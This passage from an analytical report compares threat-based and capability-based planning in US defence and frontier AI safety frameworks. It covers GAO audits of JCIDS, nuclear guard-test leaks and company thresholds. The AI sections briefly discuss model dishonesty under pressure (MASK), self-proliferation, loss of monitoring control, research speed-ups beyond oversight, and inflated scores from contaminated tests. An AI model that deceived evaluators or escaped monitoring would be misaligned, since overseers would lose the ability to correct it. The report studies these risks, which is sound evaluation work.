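The current strategy, published in January 2026, is threat-based in the sense used here. It puts defence of the homeland first and deterring China second, and it discusses Russia, Iran and North Korea by name. It still calls for preparing for two conflicts, but makes allies responsible for the second. Classified guidance from March 2025 reportedly went further, naming China as the "sole pacing threat" and defining the "sole pacing scenario" as a Chinese seizure of Taiwan while the United States also defends its homeland. If that is accurate, the department has gone back to a single bounding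 threat and something close to a point scenario, the combination that Davis criticised.

Outsiders can't tell how much this affects the forces, because the public strategy doesn't mention Taiwan or discuss the size of the military. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also reports that an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticized the strategy for implying that the United States can deal with higher and lower threats at once, even though it ranks them by importance. Such a ranking does little to help planners decide what to leave undone.

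### Borrowing the method

The US Department of Homeland Security began to adopt capabilities-based planning in 2004, after President Bush ordered it to set a national goal for preparedness against all hazards, natural disasters as well as attacks. *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005) compares the department's efforts with military practice. Military planners serve commanders with missions to carry out, whereas homeland security officials had to set standards for state and local agencies, whose federal funding would depend on meeting them. The officials had consultants draft long documents and then asked the agencies for comments, which left many agencies confused about the method's purpose.

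Officials chose 15 scenarios to identify the capabilities the country needed. Caudle reports concern that the set focused far too much on terrorism for a policy meant to cover all hazards, and that it ignored the very long term. Her article appeared in August 2005, the month Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast. The timing makes the concern look prescient, although a bad hurricane response can have many causes besides the choice of planning scenarios.

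The department had adopted a method meant to avoid depending on particular threats, but its choice of examples made the method depend on them again. Designers of general AI tests face the same problem when they pick proxy tasks. If most tasks in a cyber suite involve breaking into software, the designers have made a judgement about how attacks happen, even if they never wrote down a threat.

Canada took up capabilities-based planning too, and its joint operations command later commissioned Borzillo and colleagues to compare the alternatives. They find that threat-based planning lets a country match its strategy and purchases to an enemy's weaknesses, but may leave it with equipment that is little use against anyone else. Capabilities-based planning suits uncertain threats and tight budgets. It is harder to explain to voters, though, and becomes expensive if a country tries to prepare for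 every kind of conflict.

When the United States concentrates on China and Russia, it may press middle-sized allies such as Canada to adapt their forces, whether or not they see the threats the same way. Canada can then end up planning around an enemy that another country partly chose. AI developers who build their tests around a government's list of threats are in a similar position.

Borzillo and colleagues also describe Israel as a country that never stopped planning against specific enemies. Under its military doctrine, Israel builds its forces around a concrete scenario of fighting a non-state enemy. Hamas is such an enemy, yet its attack in October 2023 still took Israel by surprise. Planners can know who the attacker is and still be wrong about what it can do and when it will act.

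### Does a plan need an enemy?

Michael Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel, made the best-known attack on capabilities-based planning in a 2015 USNI News article. He complained that the Pentagon was planning against a "fog bank", an opponent with advanced weapons but no geography, culture, allies, objectives or preferred way of fighting. Strategy means exploiting a particular enemy's weaknesses, so in his view the method left no room for strategy and only provided a reason to buy advanced technology.

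Pietrucha's main example is a short-range stealth fighter, whose value depends on where it will fight. It would have been a very good idea in Europe in 1990, because NATO had many well-protected airfields close to the likely battlefield. In the western Pacific, the distances are so great that range and payload matter much more than stealth. He thought that Okinawa was the only workable base for using such aircraft against China, and that Chinese missiles could destroy it.

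Johnson makes the same point with a missile with a range of 1,000 miles. It could hit Moscow if fired from NATO territory, and Russia might assume it carried a nuclear warhead, but if fired from Guam it would fall into the sea before reaching China. Without a place and an enemy, planners can only ask for longer range and more missiles, and they can't tell when they have enough. This is one way requirements inflate, and it is the best argument for threat-based design in the dispute.

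Pietrucha is less convincing on deterrence. He lists groups and governments that capabilities-based planning failed to deter, including al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Syria, Russia and China. He concedes that nobody can know who was deterred, so the list contains only failures. He also names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as adversaries worth planning against. He accepts that they are not the only dangers, but a planner who had used those four in 2001 would have left out the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

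Tony Balasevicius took a milder position in a 2016 article for the Mackenzie Institute in Canada. He accepted that no single process suits every situation and that capabilities-based planning had been useful while the West had no obvious enemy. By 2016, he argued, that reason for using it had gone, because Russia, China and the Islamic State provided "clear and identifiable benchmarks". Russia and China have lasted well as benchmarks, but the Islamic State had slipped down the American list of threats within two years.

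The 1991 victory over Iraq has been used to support both threat-based and capability-based planning. In the 1980s the US Army designed its AirLand Battle doctrine solely to defeat a Soviet attack in central Europe, and that doctrine guided what it bought and how it trained. Balasevicius explains that the doctrine also worked in the desert because Iraq used Soviet methods, sending forces forward in successive waves that the coalition could attack far behind the front. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the same war in favour of broad capabilities. The war shows most clearly that a plan made for one enemy can work against another who fights in a similar way.

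In 2017, CSIS's *Bad Idea* called the debate between threat-based and capability-based planning largely false. It argues that both kinds of planner assess threats but differ in the range they examine. It says the narrow scenarios of the 1990s had failed, since the United States was the invader in its war with Iraq, and North Korea had not invaded the South. It blames much of the confusion on the "extraordinarily poor description" of capability-based planning in Rumsfeld's 2001 review. It says the useful question is how to divide money between gaps that planners can already see and needs that a wider set of scenarios might reveal.

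That reply works well for Davis's version of the method. His planners vary warning time, allies and terrain, so they would have noticed that a short-range fighter lacks bases in the Pacific. It works less well for the official version, because Rumsfeld's review did play down who the enemy was and where the war would be, so Pietrucha was criticising a policy the Pentagon had announced. CSIS also makes its case easier by defining threat-based planning as the study of only two specific threats. Nobody defends planning that narrow, and a planner who studied twenty named enemies in detail could still be starting from threats.

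Pietrucha's objection applies to AI tests only when evaluators start from capabilities and never specify which attackers, in which settings, they are using a score to assess.

### What a handful of wars can show

Cohen checked the predictions in American defence reviews against later events, usually over five years. Of 66 predictions, he judged 40 true, 12 partly true and 8 false, and it was too early to judge the other 6. So 52 of the 60 he could judge, or 87%, were at least partly right. Most concerned long-term trends, such as China's investment in missiles and submarines. But the reviews did not mention the September 11 attacks, the second Iraq war, the Arab Spring, the rise of the Islamic State or Russia's attack on Ukraine.

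Both results are possible because they measure different things. The 87% is the share of predictions that came true. Coverage is the share of actual events that the planners had considered, and by that measure the reviews did badly. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it only confirmed that every test in its suite measures what it is supposed to. To learn about coverage, it would have to start from real incidents and check whether any of its tests were relevant to them.

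Counting how often planners prepared for the wars that came can understate the value of their planning, because preparing for a war can deter it. North Korea, for example, may have held back from invading South Korea because American forces were ready. If so, the record of wars contains only the cases that planners neglected. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a dangerous capability and blocks it may prevent the incident that would have shown the test was useful.

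The history also can't show how the other method would have done. The United States has fought only a few large wars since 1993. Several generations of planners had shaped the forces used in each, and there is no comparison case in which the Pentagon planned for the same wars differently. It isn't clear that the method made much difference to the forces. CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defence budgets, found that each of the four reviews after Aspin's added scenarios and requirements, which helped the armed services justify programmes they already had. In its view, actual operations and budget cuts did more than planning policies to change what the military could do. Cohen likewise found that budget cuts drove decisions more than world events did, at least in the short run.

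He concludes that a country with this record should build a balanced force that can do many things fairly well, and keep some spare capacity for what it hasn't foreseen. The advice is sensible for an army because it can send the same soldiers to a war that nobody planned for. A finished AI test can't be redirected in this way, so evaluators need to keep some time and staff in reserve to build new tests when an unexpected kind of misuse appears.

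Unlike historians of defence planning, evaluators can give the same model both threat-based and capability-based tests before its release, record what each leads them to expect, and compare those expectations with the misuse that follows.

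## What auditors found when requirements were set and tested

Wars are a slow and uncertain test of a planning method, but auditors can examine the planning itself. They can check who proposed each requirement, how many proposals were rejected, and whether anyone changed an assumption to see how it affected the results. In the 2000s the Pentagon used both designs at once, approving new weapons through a capability-based process and sizing its forces with a scenario-based one.

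Some of the faults auditors found come from the design, and others from who controlled it. A rough test is whether a fault would remain if people with nothing to gain ran the process.

### A process that approved whatever it finished

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld complained in a memo that the Pentagon's system for setting weapon requirements "continues to require things that ought not to be required" and leaves out things that troops need. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) explains that under this system, each armed service developed weapons to counter specific threats, based on its own vision of future war. The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) replaced the system in 2003, after the department switched to capabilities-based planning.

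Under JCIDS, a sponsor, usually the Army, Navy or Air Force, assessed what American forces could not do and wrote a proposal describing the gap and some ways to fill it. The most important proposals went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which is chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and includes the services' second-ranking officers. If the council "validated" the gap, the sponsor compared possible solutions and submitted a second document stating what the chosen weapon had to do. A third document followed before production.

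GAO reviewed 203 proposals that had gone to the council since 2003. The council had validated all 140 that had finished the process. Another 57 were still under review, and 6 were inactive because their sponsors had not resubmitted them after reviewers sent them back.

The reviewers were less lenient than their perfect approval rate suggests, since they often returned proposals for more analysis or technical corrections. But they were checking whether a sponsor had made its case properly, not whether one service's gap mattered more than another's.

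The capability-based design helps explain why. A capability gap is the difference between what a force can do and what somebody would like it to do, and an honest analyst can nearly always find one. To reject a proposal, the council would have had to show that the gap was unimportant, or less important than another. Without a particular enemy, place and date, it had little basis for estimating what would go wrong if the gap stayed open.

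GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* (2011) shows how hard it had become to compare gaps between proposals. A proposal for electronic health records ranked its gaps from 1 to 10, while one for mobile command systems labelled half of its gaps "high" priority and the other half "medium". Nobody could tell from these priorities whether the sixth gap in health records mattered more than a "medium" gap in command systems.

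The council could turn down a requirement when it had something to weigh it against. US special forces wanted V-22 aircraft to be able to land on a new Navy transport ship, which would have required a major redesign and delayed the ship by several years. The council agreed that the need was valid but approved the ship without this capability, and asked for a study of how to meet the need later.

Planners can still make this kind of choice when they plan for broad capabilities. GAO found that successful companies treat possible products as parts of one portfolio and reject some early. JCIDS, by contrast, considered proposals one at a time. It had adopted the language of capabilities but not the fixed budget that Davis's version of capabilities-based planning depends on.

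A suite of general AI tests can grow in the same way. Almost any new task measures some real ability, so a designer who can add tasks without dropping others has little reason to leave any out.

### How much requirement inflation was there?

The number of major weapon programmes rose from 77 to 93 after JCIDS began. GAO also reports that the estimated cost of finishing the major programmes grew by 130% between fiscal years 2000 and 2007, while annual funding for them grew by 67%. The yearly figures give weaker support than these increases do to the claim that a capability-based process inflates requirements. The last column shows the remaining cost divided by that year's funding.

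| Fiscal year | Annual funding ($ billion) | Cost remaining ($ billion) | Years of funding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 94 | 403 | 4.3 |
| 2001 | 104 | 338 | 3.3 |
| 2002 | 111 | 367 | 3.3 |
| 2003 | 137 | 716 | 5.2 |
| 2004 | 148 | 780 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 165 | 910 | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 157 | 998 | 6.4 |
| 2007 | 160 | 927 | 5.8 |

Two-thirds of the increase came between 2002 and 2003. GAO marks 2004 as the start of JCIDS in this series, and from then to 2007 the remaining cost rose by 19% and funding by 8%. The backlog therefore grew somewhat under JCIDS, but most of the growth happened under the older system, in which the services built weapons against specific threats.

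A weapon can also cost more than its sponsor predicted even if nobody has added a requirement. And the United States was fighting two wars, so some of the 16 extra programmes may have met real needs. The audit gives good evidence that JCIDS failed to match requirements to the available money, but much weaker evidence that it caused the mismatch.

### The services as sponsors and judges

JCIDS was supposed to serve the whole force, especially the combatant commands, the headquarters that plan and run military operations. But of 90 initial proposals that GAO examined, the services sponsored 60 and the combatant commands only 12. Each command sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a yearly list of its most urgent gaps, but these seldom became JCIDS proposals. Officials at several commands said they had to find a service with a similar need and build a coalition to get their own need met.

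Staffing explains much of this. The Army and the Air Force told GAO that they had several hundred people working on capabilities planning. Most of the boards that reviewed proposals for the council had 12 or fewer members. The analysis behind one proposal could cost several million dollars and take several staff years, so the boards mostly commented on documents that others had written.

The reviewers sometimes found a joint solution. When the Navy proposed a precision landing system, for example, one board noticed that the Air Force needed something similar and that a single proposal could cover both. But the services did not combine their drone programs, and the Army gave the company already building the Air Force's Predator a separate contract to develop the similar Warrior.

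Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, thinks the council's membership was the problem. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, he describes the vice chiefs' attitude as "We'll support your requirements if you support our requirements". GAO's audits did not establish that the officers bargained this way, but such bargains would produce a perfect approval rate. This fault lies in who controls approval, and it would do as much harm in a threat-based process if the same officers approved one another's threats.

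In 2009 Congress tried to make the council stricter by requiring it to ensure that sponsors considered trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance. GAO then looked at the seven major programmes whose requirements the council reviewed in the 2010 fiscal year, and found that the council had considered trade-offs for four of them. In one of the four, the Air Force had changed a rescue helicopter's range, speed, payload and cabin space to save money. For two of the remaining three programmes, a landing system and a landing craft, the council received short descriptions of the alternatives without their costs or schedules. For the third, an upgrade to a patrol aircraft, it received summaries of earlier studies that did not explicitly address the upgrade's cost, schedule or performance.

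The council's reviews also came at the wrong times. The services made their most important trade-offs when they compared solutions, between the council's first and second reviews. The council had no cost figures to weigh at the first review, and by the second the sponsor had spent years developing its preferred technology. For the landing system, the council saw a summary of the comparison four years after it ended.

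The council also reviewed 15 programmes whose costs had risen sharply, and it did not change a key performance requirement in any of them. This was partly understandable because most of the programmes were already in production, when loosening a requirement may save little, and the department said that requirements were not the main cause of the cost growth. However, one of the 15, a family of communications terminals, was still in development. The council concluded that nobody could meet the terminals' requirements affordably, but it asked for alternatives rather than dropping any requirements straight away.

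Only two of the seven cost estimates included an analysis of how the cost would change if the assumptions changed. Sponsors left assumptions untested in a process that had no fixed scenario, though defenders of capabilities-based planning often present untested assumptions as a fault of fixed scenarios.

### Slow, but nobody knew how slow

The council took an average of 319 days to validate an initial proposal and 242 days to validate the later document about a specific weapon. These averages leave out the proposals still waiting in 2008, which had already been in the process for well over 400 days on average. Sponsors could also spend a year or more preparing a proposal. According to GAO, the Army bypassed the normal process to get a $2 billion communications network to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The troops got better communications sooner, and the Army avoided the oversight normally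 given to a programme of that size.

On Congress's orders, the Joint Staff (which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs) narrowed the council's role in 2018 to requirements that affect more than one service. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) could not determine whether this had made the process faster, because the Joint Staff's database was unreliable. Opening an approved document could replace its approval date with the date it was opened. The database also listed an Army programme as approved after about 800 days, although the Army had withdrawn it.

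The official guideline was 103 days, which was not based on measurements of real reviews. None of the 12 programmes in GAO's sample had met it. The sample was too small to represent the whole process, and some of the delay came from the services' own internal reviews. Officials who had written the documents also thought that other offices' comments improved them, so not all the time was wasted.

### Scenarios that took two years to write

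Support for Strategic Analysis, the scenario-based process, began in 2002 to prevent the kind of gaming that the National Research Council described, in which each service chose assumptions that favoured its own forces. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) reports officials as saying that Rumsfeld had no objective way to choose between, for example, more ships for the Navy and more fighters for the Air Force. The department therefore decided to write shared scenarios for every service to start from.

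Each scenario had three layers:

- a short description of the threat, American aims and the enemy's abilities
- a plan for fighting the war, with the main forces involved, such as ships and fighter squadrons
- a "Detailed View" listing the numbers and types of units needed

The services wanted the third layer for their computer models of whole campaigns, but it took one to two years to build and approve for a single scenario, and it was so detailed that analysts found it hard to vary. The Pentagon's cost and programme analysis office stopped making new third layers in 2012. Some of the detail then moved into the second layer, which slowed its production too, and the Joint Staff stopped writing second-layer plans in 2015. By September 2018 no threat had a Detailed View, and the Joint Staff had retired all the existing war plans as outdated or out of line with the new defence strategy.

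These faults come mainly from the design. Even a neutral team would need a long time to specify a whole war, and intelligence about the enemy would change while it worked. The problem is worse for AI evaluators, because developers release new models every few months. A replica of one target that took two years to build would arrive several model generations late, unless its builders made it easy to update.

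The services also gamed the new process, although it was meant to prevent this. They helped to write the scenarios, and officials told GAO that the services used this role to get their favoured forces into the common starting point. The services then kept their own analysis close to that starting point, so the results supported the forces they were already planning to buy. They no longer each chose their own assumptions, as they had in the 1990s, but they could all shape the shared ones.

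Some of those assumptions were doubtful. All four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, while reporting readiness problems that would take at least four years to fix. The war plans relied on overwhelming force, which policy officials considered unrealistic against an advanced enemy. The services seldom tested such assumptions because they feared that bold analysis would put their own forces at risk, had few analysts to spare, and believed they could change only a small part of their budgets in any year.

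One exception was an Air Force study for its 2019 budget, which examined how risk would change with different rates of buying F-35 fighters and different spending on munitions and base defence. The study found that the Air Force could lower the risk by holding F-35 purchases steady instead of increasing them, and spending the savings on munitions. Senior leaders had to direct the services to do this kind of work. When the department updated three scenarios in 2018, it encouraged the services to vary the assumptions but did not require it.

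The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations but asked GAO to acknowledge that the process had been poorly implemented and was not fundamentally unsound. It also said that the services routinely tested assumptions for internal use. The department had reason to question the evidence, since much of the criticism came from officials in the three offices that led the process, two of which had since pulled out of it. The services, the main users of the scenarios, called them critical to their budget planning.

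*Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016), a RAND study that Congress requested, had already reached a harsher conclusion. It found that successive defence secretaries had asked for broad, adaptable forces, but that the process narrowed a rich set of scenarios to a few specific cases resting on countless assumptions. The process also accepted the services' existing programmes uncritically. Davis recommended replacing the process with simpler models that could cover more uncertainty, along with human wargames.

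Davis had advocated this since 2002, so his conclusion is no surprise. But he also reports that giving up detailed modelling hurt the department. Its cost and programme analysis office disbanded its campaign-modelling team in 2011, which hampered the 2014 defence review.

### Guards who had seen the attack

Security tests at nuclear sites are a closer parallel to an AI test, because they use mock attackers. The authorities define a "design basis threat", which sets out the numbers, weapons and skills of the attackers that a site's guards must be able to defeat.

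In June 2003 the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which handles highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, tested its guards with four attack scenarios. The guards did better than computer simulations had predicted, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the test, and judged the results tainted and unreliable. Guards also described improprieties going back to the 1980s, in which defenders had learned beforehand which building and wall the attackers would choose, or whether to expect a diversion.

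The people who gave the guards access were responsible for the leak, but it was useful because the test had only four scenarios, and a defender who knows all four can prepare for the entire test. Seeing a few examples would have helped much less if the testers had drawn their attacks at random from a large set of possible scenarios. An AI model's score is inflated in a similar way when the test's tasks were in its training data, but that makes the model look more dangerous than it is, whereas the leak at Y-12 made the site look safer.

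People can also game a reference threat before any test. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threat that commercial power plants had to be ready for. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found the process generally logical. But the commission's threat assessment staff had asked the industry to comment on their draft and changed some recommendations after the industry objected, for instance to certain weapons. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO replied that the process made it appear that the commission had based the threat on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against.

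The commission had to decide both how strong an attacker might be and how much of the defence a private company should provide. A company can reasonably have a say in what it must pay for, but its budget is not evidence of how many attackers will come. GAO recommended that an office other than the threat assessment staff collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force should have to defend against. These changes would keep the design threat-based but change who could influence it.

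Power companies had to pay for their own guards, so the pressure here was to make the requirement smaller, whereas the services gained from demanding requirements because they wanted larger forces. An AI developer that writes the threat scenarios for its own models is in a position more like that of the power companies, because a severe scenario could force it to add safeguards or delay a release.

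### Ranking problems instead of approving requirements

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS, the military's joint requirements process. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), a version of the order dated November 7, sets out the replacement. Each service approves its own requirements, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council stops validating their documents except where the law requires it.

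The council's new job is to rank the military's "key operational problems" every year, drawing on the National Defense Strategy and joint plans for fighting future wars. In each budget cycle, a new board led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs takes up the top problems. It can recommend starting, changing or ending programmes, and pay for solutions from a reserve fund that the department holds back from the services' budgets. Another new body works with companies to refine the problems and run experiments.

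Counting from the November version, the department had until early March 2026 to set up the board and give the council its new role, and the services had until early May to report the first findings from reviews of their own processes. The reserve fund starts with the 2027 budget. The Office of the Secretary of War gave the Joint Staff 15 days to decide on any requirement that still needs joint approval.

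A key operational problem resembles one of Davis's operational challenges, such as destroying mobile missile launchers. It is more specific than a capability gap but less specific than a point scenario. Ranking the problems and linking them to funding also fixes the worst design fault in JCIDS, which GAO had been asking the department to fix since 2008.

Many former officials welcomed the change. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* quotes Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, on the council and its process: "They never met a military service requirement they didn't like". Eric Felt, a former Air Force space official, observed that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from JCIDS. This suggests that avoiding JCIDS helped, but the department may have exempted them because they were urgent or had strong backing,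 which would have helped them anyway.

The doubts are about control over the services, which sponsored two-thirds of the initial proposals under JCIDS and now approve their own requirements. The council hardly ever refused them, so they may not get many more requirements approved than before. The more likely problem is that other parts of the military will no longer see what each service is building. A senior service official told Breaking Defense that the council's review had been an important check on rigour. The official said that the Army, for example, might buy small drones for the Pacific when commanders there need aircraft that can cover vast distances.

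Gunzinger considers the new system clearly better than JCIDS, but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that leaving out the Pentagon's policy office was "a huge mistake". That office writes the defence strategy, which is supposed to supply the problems to be ranked, while budget and Joint Staff officials prepare the new board's decisions. If he is right, the ranking could come to favour problems that suit existing budgets. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official who had campaigned against JCIDS, found it unclear how the new system would take account of the combatant commanders' needs.

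Officials will find it hard to tell whether the new process is faster than JCIDS. Unless the Joint Staff has repaired its database since the 2021 audit, they will have no reliable figure for how long JCIDS took. Critics often said 800 days, which is plausible if the count includes the sponsor's preparation, but GAO measured only eight to ten months for the council's review in 2008.

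## What AI developers and regulators have written down

AI developers set most of their own testing requirements, much as the armed services did under JCIDS. They publish these requirements in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model comes too close to posing one.

In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). These are general abilities, so a developer that built one test for each would be using capability-based design. Anthropic published the first company framework later that year, in September, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

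Most companies now claim to start from threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes developers mapping the ways different actors could use a model to cause extreme harm. Companies' frameworks differ in how much this mapping shapes their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes outcome-based thresholds, which define threat scenarios, from capability thresholds, which specify an ability that matters in a scenario. Meta comes closest to using outcome-based thresholds, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use capability thresholds. In 2025, xAI tied release to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

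### Meta starts from the catastrophe

Meta's first framework dates from February 2025, according to the entry *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Meta has since replaced it with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the new version, staff and outside experts list catastrophic outcomes, then the threat scenarios that could produce each one, and then the "enabling capabilities" a model would need, before turning to tests. Meta says it uses this order because the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than the abilities of models.

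One of Meta's cyber scenarios is close to the hospital example. An AI system helps attackers break into an organisation with security typical of its kind, perhaps to demand a ransom, for much less money or time than they would need without it. The enabling capabilities Meta lists for this scenario include mapping a network, running an intrusion undetected, and writing personalised phishing messages on a massive scale. Phishing can yield stolen passwords, so the list also covers break-ins that use them.

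In biology, Meta's method produces a list of general abilities. Meta says a model would need "graduate level knowledge in biology, biochemistry, and chemistry", among other things, to help small groups with little skill. For all three scenarios with skilled groups, it lists PhD-level knowledge of the relevant specialties. A capability-based designer might write much the same test. The threat model mainly helps Meta interpret the result, because it specifies who would need the knowledge and what they would do with it.

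Meta handles loss of control differently, because it thinks many of the possible harms are unforeseeable. It instead tracks whether it is losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use. Meta's research suggests that many routes to catastrophe include failures like these. Tracking these failures is a good answer to the objection that nobody can list every threat, as long as the unknown routes also include them.

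Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons, so outsiders can't properly check what the scenarios cover. The company also acknowledges that it can't have anticipated every scenario. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level.

### OpenAI's rule for what to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from broad areas of capability, but OpenAI tracks an area only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

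- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using older tools, such as those of 2021.
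- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

OpenAI credits Meta's first framework with informing this list. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI tracks biological capabilities because they meet this rule. Suppose someone with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the laboratory skill. A model explains the procedures and helps fix the failures, and the person succeeds and releases the pathogen. This is an identifiable causal path, and evaluators can test how well a model gives such help. The attack could kill thousands, nobody could undo the release, and the same person probably could not have managed it in 2021.

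The "High" threshold is based on that path. A model reaches it if it gives such novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The more severe "Critical" threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

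OpenAI then builds tests around five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would mean that a model may have crossed the threshold. Evaluators can follow up with slower studies, including laboratory work. The final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence, not just test scores.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the threat models, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts may advise, but the framework doesn't require their approval for a threat model.

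The rule can also miss dangerous abilities, because OpenAI won't fully track an ability if nobody can yet trace how it would cause severe harm, or if nobody can measure it well. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower tier, called Research Categories, which have no thresholds. One reason was that attackers face large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, and another was that OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The physical barriers are evidence of lower risk, but the lack of classified information only shows that OpenAI can't measure the risk.

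OpenAI's cyber thresholds are less closely tied to a threat than its biological thresholds, which specify a novice or an expert. The High cyber threshold covers any model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this threshold vague and the Critical one "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI decided that a model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the decision on benchmarks and on expert-led tests against a well-defended browser and operating system, which provide evidence of the model's ability but don't specify an attacker or victim.

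For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. So the threshold had consequences, although OpenAI wrote it, ran most of the process and decided when the safeguards were good enough for release.

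### The same threat, different thresholds

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also set capability thresholds with threats in mind. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed their definitions to the threats that need the strictest governance, and in April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. They add requirements, but they also cover the less severe risks that a company leaves out when it reserves its top level for the worst threats.

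Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The table compares them with those of other developers.

| Developer and threshold | Who gets help | What the help must achieve | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Success at complex laboratory work, or a more damaging attack | Tools without general-purpose AI |
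| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic technical training | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full process without a human | Not stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and using, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not stated |
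| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The companies describe similar people and similar harms but use different baselines. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons includes the chatbots of 2023, while OpenAI's for known weapons is limited to the tools of 2021. The same model will therefore seem to add more when evaluators use the 2021 baseline. Still, any fixed date is better than comparing each model only with the one before it.

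A threat model doesn't determine the number for a threshold either. Both OpenAI and Anthropic worry that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to oversee it. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the rate of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a sustained fivefold speed-up compared with 2024. The measures aren't identical, but neither number follows from the company's threat model.

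### xAI's two numbers

In its August framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark had to be below 50%. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Anyone with the results could check whether these conditions are met, which is an advantage over conditions that use words like "meaningful". But the first number measures whether safeguards work and the second measures a tendency to lie, so neither measures a dangerous capability. xAI also named four capability benchmarks, covering virology, hazardous knowledge, laboratory protocols and hacking, but set no limits on their scores.

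The limits were also loose. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions would pass. If each rewording of a question had an independent 4% chance of success, a user who tried 20 versions would have a 56% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is a rough illustration, but it shows that a low average can hide a serious weakness. The second condition would allow a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure.

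xAI did use threat modelling elsewhere. With outside experts, it identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies, and built filters to block help with them. It hadn't yet found equivalent steps for cyberattacks. Its framework was therefore a mixture, in which threats guided the safeguards and benchmark scores guided the release decision.

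In December, xAI (2025) issued a new version that kept both conditions. In June, xAI (2026) replaced it with a framework modelled on the EU's Code of Practice. The new framework's sections on assessing and accepting risk include neither number and no benchmarks. Instead, xAI says that it has developed risk scenarios with causes, potential harms and safeguards, and that it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable.

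xAI's written framework has moved towards threat-based design. But it now uses the word "acceptable" where it used to give numbers such as "1 in 20", so outsiders can no longer compare a result with a published threshold. Although the old numbers were poor thresholds, dropping them without publishing better ones made the framework harder to enforce.

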